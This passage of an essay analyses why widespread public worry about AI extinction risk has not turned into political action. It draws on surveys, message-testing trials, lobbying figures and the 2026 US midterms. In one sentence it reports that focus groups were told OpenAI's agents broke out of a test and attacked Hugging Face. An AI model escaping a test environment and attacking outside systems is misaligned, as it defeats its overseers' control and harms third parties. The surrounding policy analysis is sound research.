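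## Other reasons why concern has not become action

A voter who fears that AI could end humanity may do nothing about it, even if she knows that most of her neighbours are afraid too, because she cares more about her rent or does not know what one person could do. Her senator may never have heard the argument for taking extinction seriously, may have found it unconvincing, or may believe it but not want to anger donors. In any of these cases, telling them how many people are worried might change very little.

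### Agreeing with a pollster, voting on something else

AI has had low salience, meaning that it has weighed little when people decide how to vote or what to do. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In 2023, most Americans worried little about AI from day to day. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), only 9% of British adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. As late as November 2026, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities want AI developed more carefully but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

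Several groups have tested which messages might make people care more. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each theme. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

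Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth. But in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom saw this as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

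This method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so some themes have to score badly even if all 18 messages would have led people to act. With three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can pull down its theme's average, as happened with mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction persuade poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge a possible counterexample in the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which they credit with changing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They reply that nuclear war was not remote, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This supports the explanation based on experience but counts against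 the one based on death, because a film about nuclear war reminds people of death about as much as a warning about extinction does.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then compared how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored the maximum of 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now.

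Jobs ranked first among the messages in the American trial but well behind the environment in the British one. The American trial didn't include the environment as a theme, so this may not reflect a difference between the countries. Extinction was the weakest message in both trials. But people who think others would laugh at a petition about extinction might also say that such a message wouldn't move them to act, so pluralistic ignorance could partly explain its low score.

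Authors draw different lessons for campaigners from this research:

- Trippenbach and colleagues favour campaigning on jobs and children. They expect the resulting pressure to produce rules that reduce the more severe risks too.
- Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety might learn from the climate movement, which has linked immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term ones.
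- The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms, moving on to a real incident, and only then raising catastrophe.

Some critics would prefer campaigners to talk less about catastrophe. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) complained that September's warnings had dominated discussion of AI while people's rights were already suffering. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich had earlier tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three preregistered experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI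 Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without making them less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. Participants were still much more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi argues that public discussion should cover both. The experiments measured concern after participants read a few headlines, so they can't show whether months of coverage would draw attention away from other problems, or which headlines would get anyone to act.

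### Promising to sign

People who say they would act often don't. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI. Among those who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% signed on Change.org.

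More than a quarter of participants signed in Social Change Lab's trial, and opinion alone is unlikely to explain the large difference between this result and Battiston's. Battiston's respondents had to follow a link on the last screen of a survey after saying they would sign. Small obstacles like this may stop many sincere people from signing.

Battiston and colleagues also had some respondents read a fictitious politician's statement about AI's effects on the economy. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by about seven points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign. The researchers conclude that politicians have reason to hesitate before making AI an issue. But the statements were mainly about jobs and growth, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would respond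 to a politician who warned of extinction.

The study also measured what people think others believe, which few studies do. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 people, respondents expected the pessimistic and balanced petitions to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one. They were right, as the pessimistic and balanced petitions received 88% of the signatures. People seem to know which way public opinion leans on the economic effects of AI.

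### Officials who have never heard the argument

Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's campaign, thinks most officials are silent about extinction risk because they know nothing about it. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and helping them act. He says most policy groups treat persuasion as the hard part, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider politically acceptable. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive.

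Before a briefing, an official who has never heard the argument and one who is hiding her fear look the same. They should behave differently afterwards:

- If the argument is new to her, the briefing changes what she believes about AI. She may sign a statement that afternoon without asking who else has signed.
- If she was already worried and thought she was alone, the argument tells her little. She may be relieved that someone has raised the subject, but she will want to know which colleagues agree, and their names should influence her more than further evidence about AI.
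- If she agrees with everything and still won't sign, she probably fears the consequences.
- If she signs and never mentions the subject again, she may have other priorities, or she may only have been polite.

In Britain, many lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement soon after learning about a subject they hardly knew. This supports Alfour's argument, but the briefings also told them which experts agreed.

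A critic in the discussion below *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* looked up five randomly chosen MPs who had signed. Only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or only remarks on deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. Five is a tiny sample, and a few signatories have since sponsored amendments or a bill. Still, the check suggests that once an official has heard the case, low salience can become the obstacle to action.

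Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money. Information may be enough to get officials to sign a statement, but passing such a law requires them to accept the underlying view of AI. Alfour replied that he wants lawmakers to take a series of public steps, each harder and more important than the last. How far they get would be a good test of his claim that persuasion is easy.

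Alfour also recalls policy experts warning him that politicians could not hear about extinction or superintelligence. These experts seem to have overestimated officials' disapproval, like the staff and MPs who expected nobody to sign ControlAI's statement. Telling such advisers how lawmakers react to a frank briefing might therefore achieve more than surveying lawmakers about their private fears.

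His explanation has probably fit American officials less well since September 2026, because few members of Congress can have missed Coxon's warning. Still, a member who has read a headline about extinction may not know why engineers might lose control of an AI system, and could easily dismiss the headline as hype.

### Money, China and what one person can do

Industry lobbying is one reason officials who find the warnings convincing may still keep quiet. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 senior-level meetings on AI at the European Commission in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. Low salience therefore makes lobbying more effective, and it is hard to separate the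 two as explanations for inaction.

In the United States, companies and investors can also pay for campaigns through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side belong to a network called Leading the Future. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. This money can influence even members of Congress who receive none of it, because they may fear that the network will back their opponents.

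Gage lists the belief that regulation helps China among the network's views. An official who shares this belief can fear extinction and still oppose limits on American companies, because she may think a reckless Chinese company is more likely to cause it. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. An official with this worry might be reassured to learn that Chinese officials are afraid, but not to learn that her American colleagues are.

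Ordinary people also lack an obvious way to act. Wiblin writes that many feel powerless, and suggests that they talk to friends and colleagues, post their views online and visit their elected representatives. He adds that someone is paying for automated accounts on X to make it seem that most people oppose regulation. Journalists and officials who believe these accounts would misjudge what most people think, which is the error behind pluralistic ignorance. Wiblin thinks this probably happens, because people in AI, government and journalism spend so much time on X.

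### The midterm elections of November 2026

The congressional elections of 3 November gave some evidence on both salience and money. That morning, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called them the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Democrats won control of both houses.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, because a Democrat who is angry about AI may call it a major factor even if she would have voted for the same candidate anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise, water use and electricity bills. The 56% therefore doesn't measure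 how many votes AI decided or how many voters were thinking about extinction.

Data centres clearly mattered to voters, who by Gage's count sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres also helped shape some of the main races. A ballot measure gives a worried person an easy way to act. Her vote is secret, takes a minute and affects a building near her home, and she doesn't need to know what her neighbours think. Nobody offered voters an equally simple choice about superintelligence, so the results can't show whether they would have taken it.

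The AI industry's election spending had poor results. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. All 11 candidates targeted by two of the populist groups lost.

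This doesn't prove that campaign spending is ineffective. Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so many of these candidates would have lost regardless of who paid for the advertisements. The industry's side was also outspent, and its three largest donations totaled far more than the $27.9 million in Gage's count. A senator could reasonably worry about what the industry will spend in 2028.

The industry's groups had evidently noticed that AI was unpopular. Five days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that they were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. If fear of these groups kept members of Congress quiet, more members should speak out in 2027, after seeing the groups' candidates lose. The best evidence would be more members who kept their seats speaking out, since new members and Democratic control of committees will change the debate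 anyway.

### People who think the risk is small

Some people say nothing about extinction because they don't expect it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Rethink Priorities had found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI alone. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so naming AI probably raised the estimate. If 5% is closer to what people usually have in mind, the chance they give to extinction from AI must be even lower.

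Low estimates don't fully explain inaction. Participants in the same studies considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources.

Officials disagree about the danger too. Several Republican senators publicly dismissed the warnings of September 2026, and most of the national security professionals surveyed that summer put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. These people are not hiding a fear, and campaigners would learn from a survey of their views how much persuading they still have to do.

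Events may persuade sceptics better than warnings from prominent figures do. In July, Engagious told its focus groups that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The August script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the shift.

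Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included an emergency "kill switch" and a duty to report incidents. An official who thinks the idea of extinction from AI is absurd could still vote for both. Disagreement about extinction risk therefore explains silence about extinction better than it explains the lack of safety laws.

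### If everyone learned the true level of concern

The effect of everyone learning how worried other people are would depend on which explanations are correct. Suppose the public learned that in the autumn of 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, and officials also learned how many of their colleagues are worried. More than one explanation may apply to the same person, so the figures could remove one obstacle without changing her behaviour.

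| Explanation | What the public would do | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Worried people who felt alone start to talk about extinction | Worried members speak out, especially if they learn the figures together |
| Low salience | People agree that AI is dangerous and keep voting on other issues | They see few votes in the subject and leave it alone |
| Unfamiliarity | Some look up the argument, and a few of them act | Few turn out to be worried, and a briefing changes more minds than the figures do |
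| Lobbying and campaign money | Little changes | They speak out only if they expect voters to reward them by more than donors punish them |
| Fear of losing to China | Support grows for a treaty, but less for acting alone | They wait for signs that China would accept limits |
| No obvious act | People stay worried and do nothing, unless the figures come with something to sign or vote on | They support a bill once someone has drafted it |
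| Disagreement | Most sceptics keep their view, though some go along with the majority | Sceptics see that many colleagues agree with them, and may become more outspoken |
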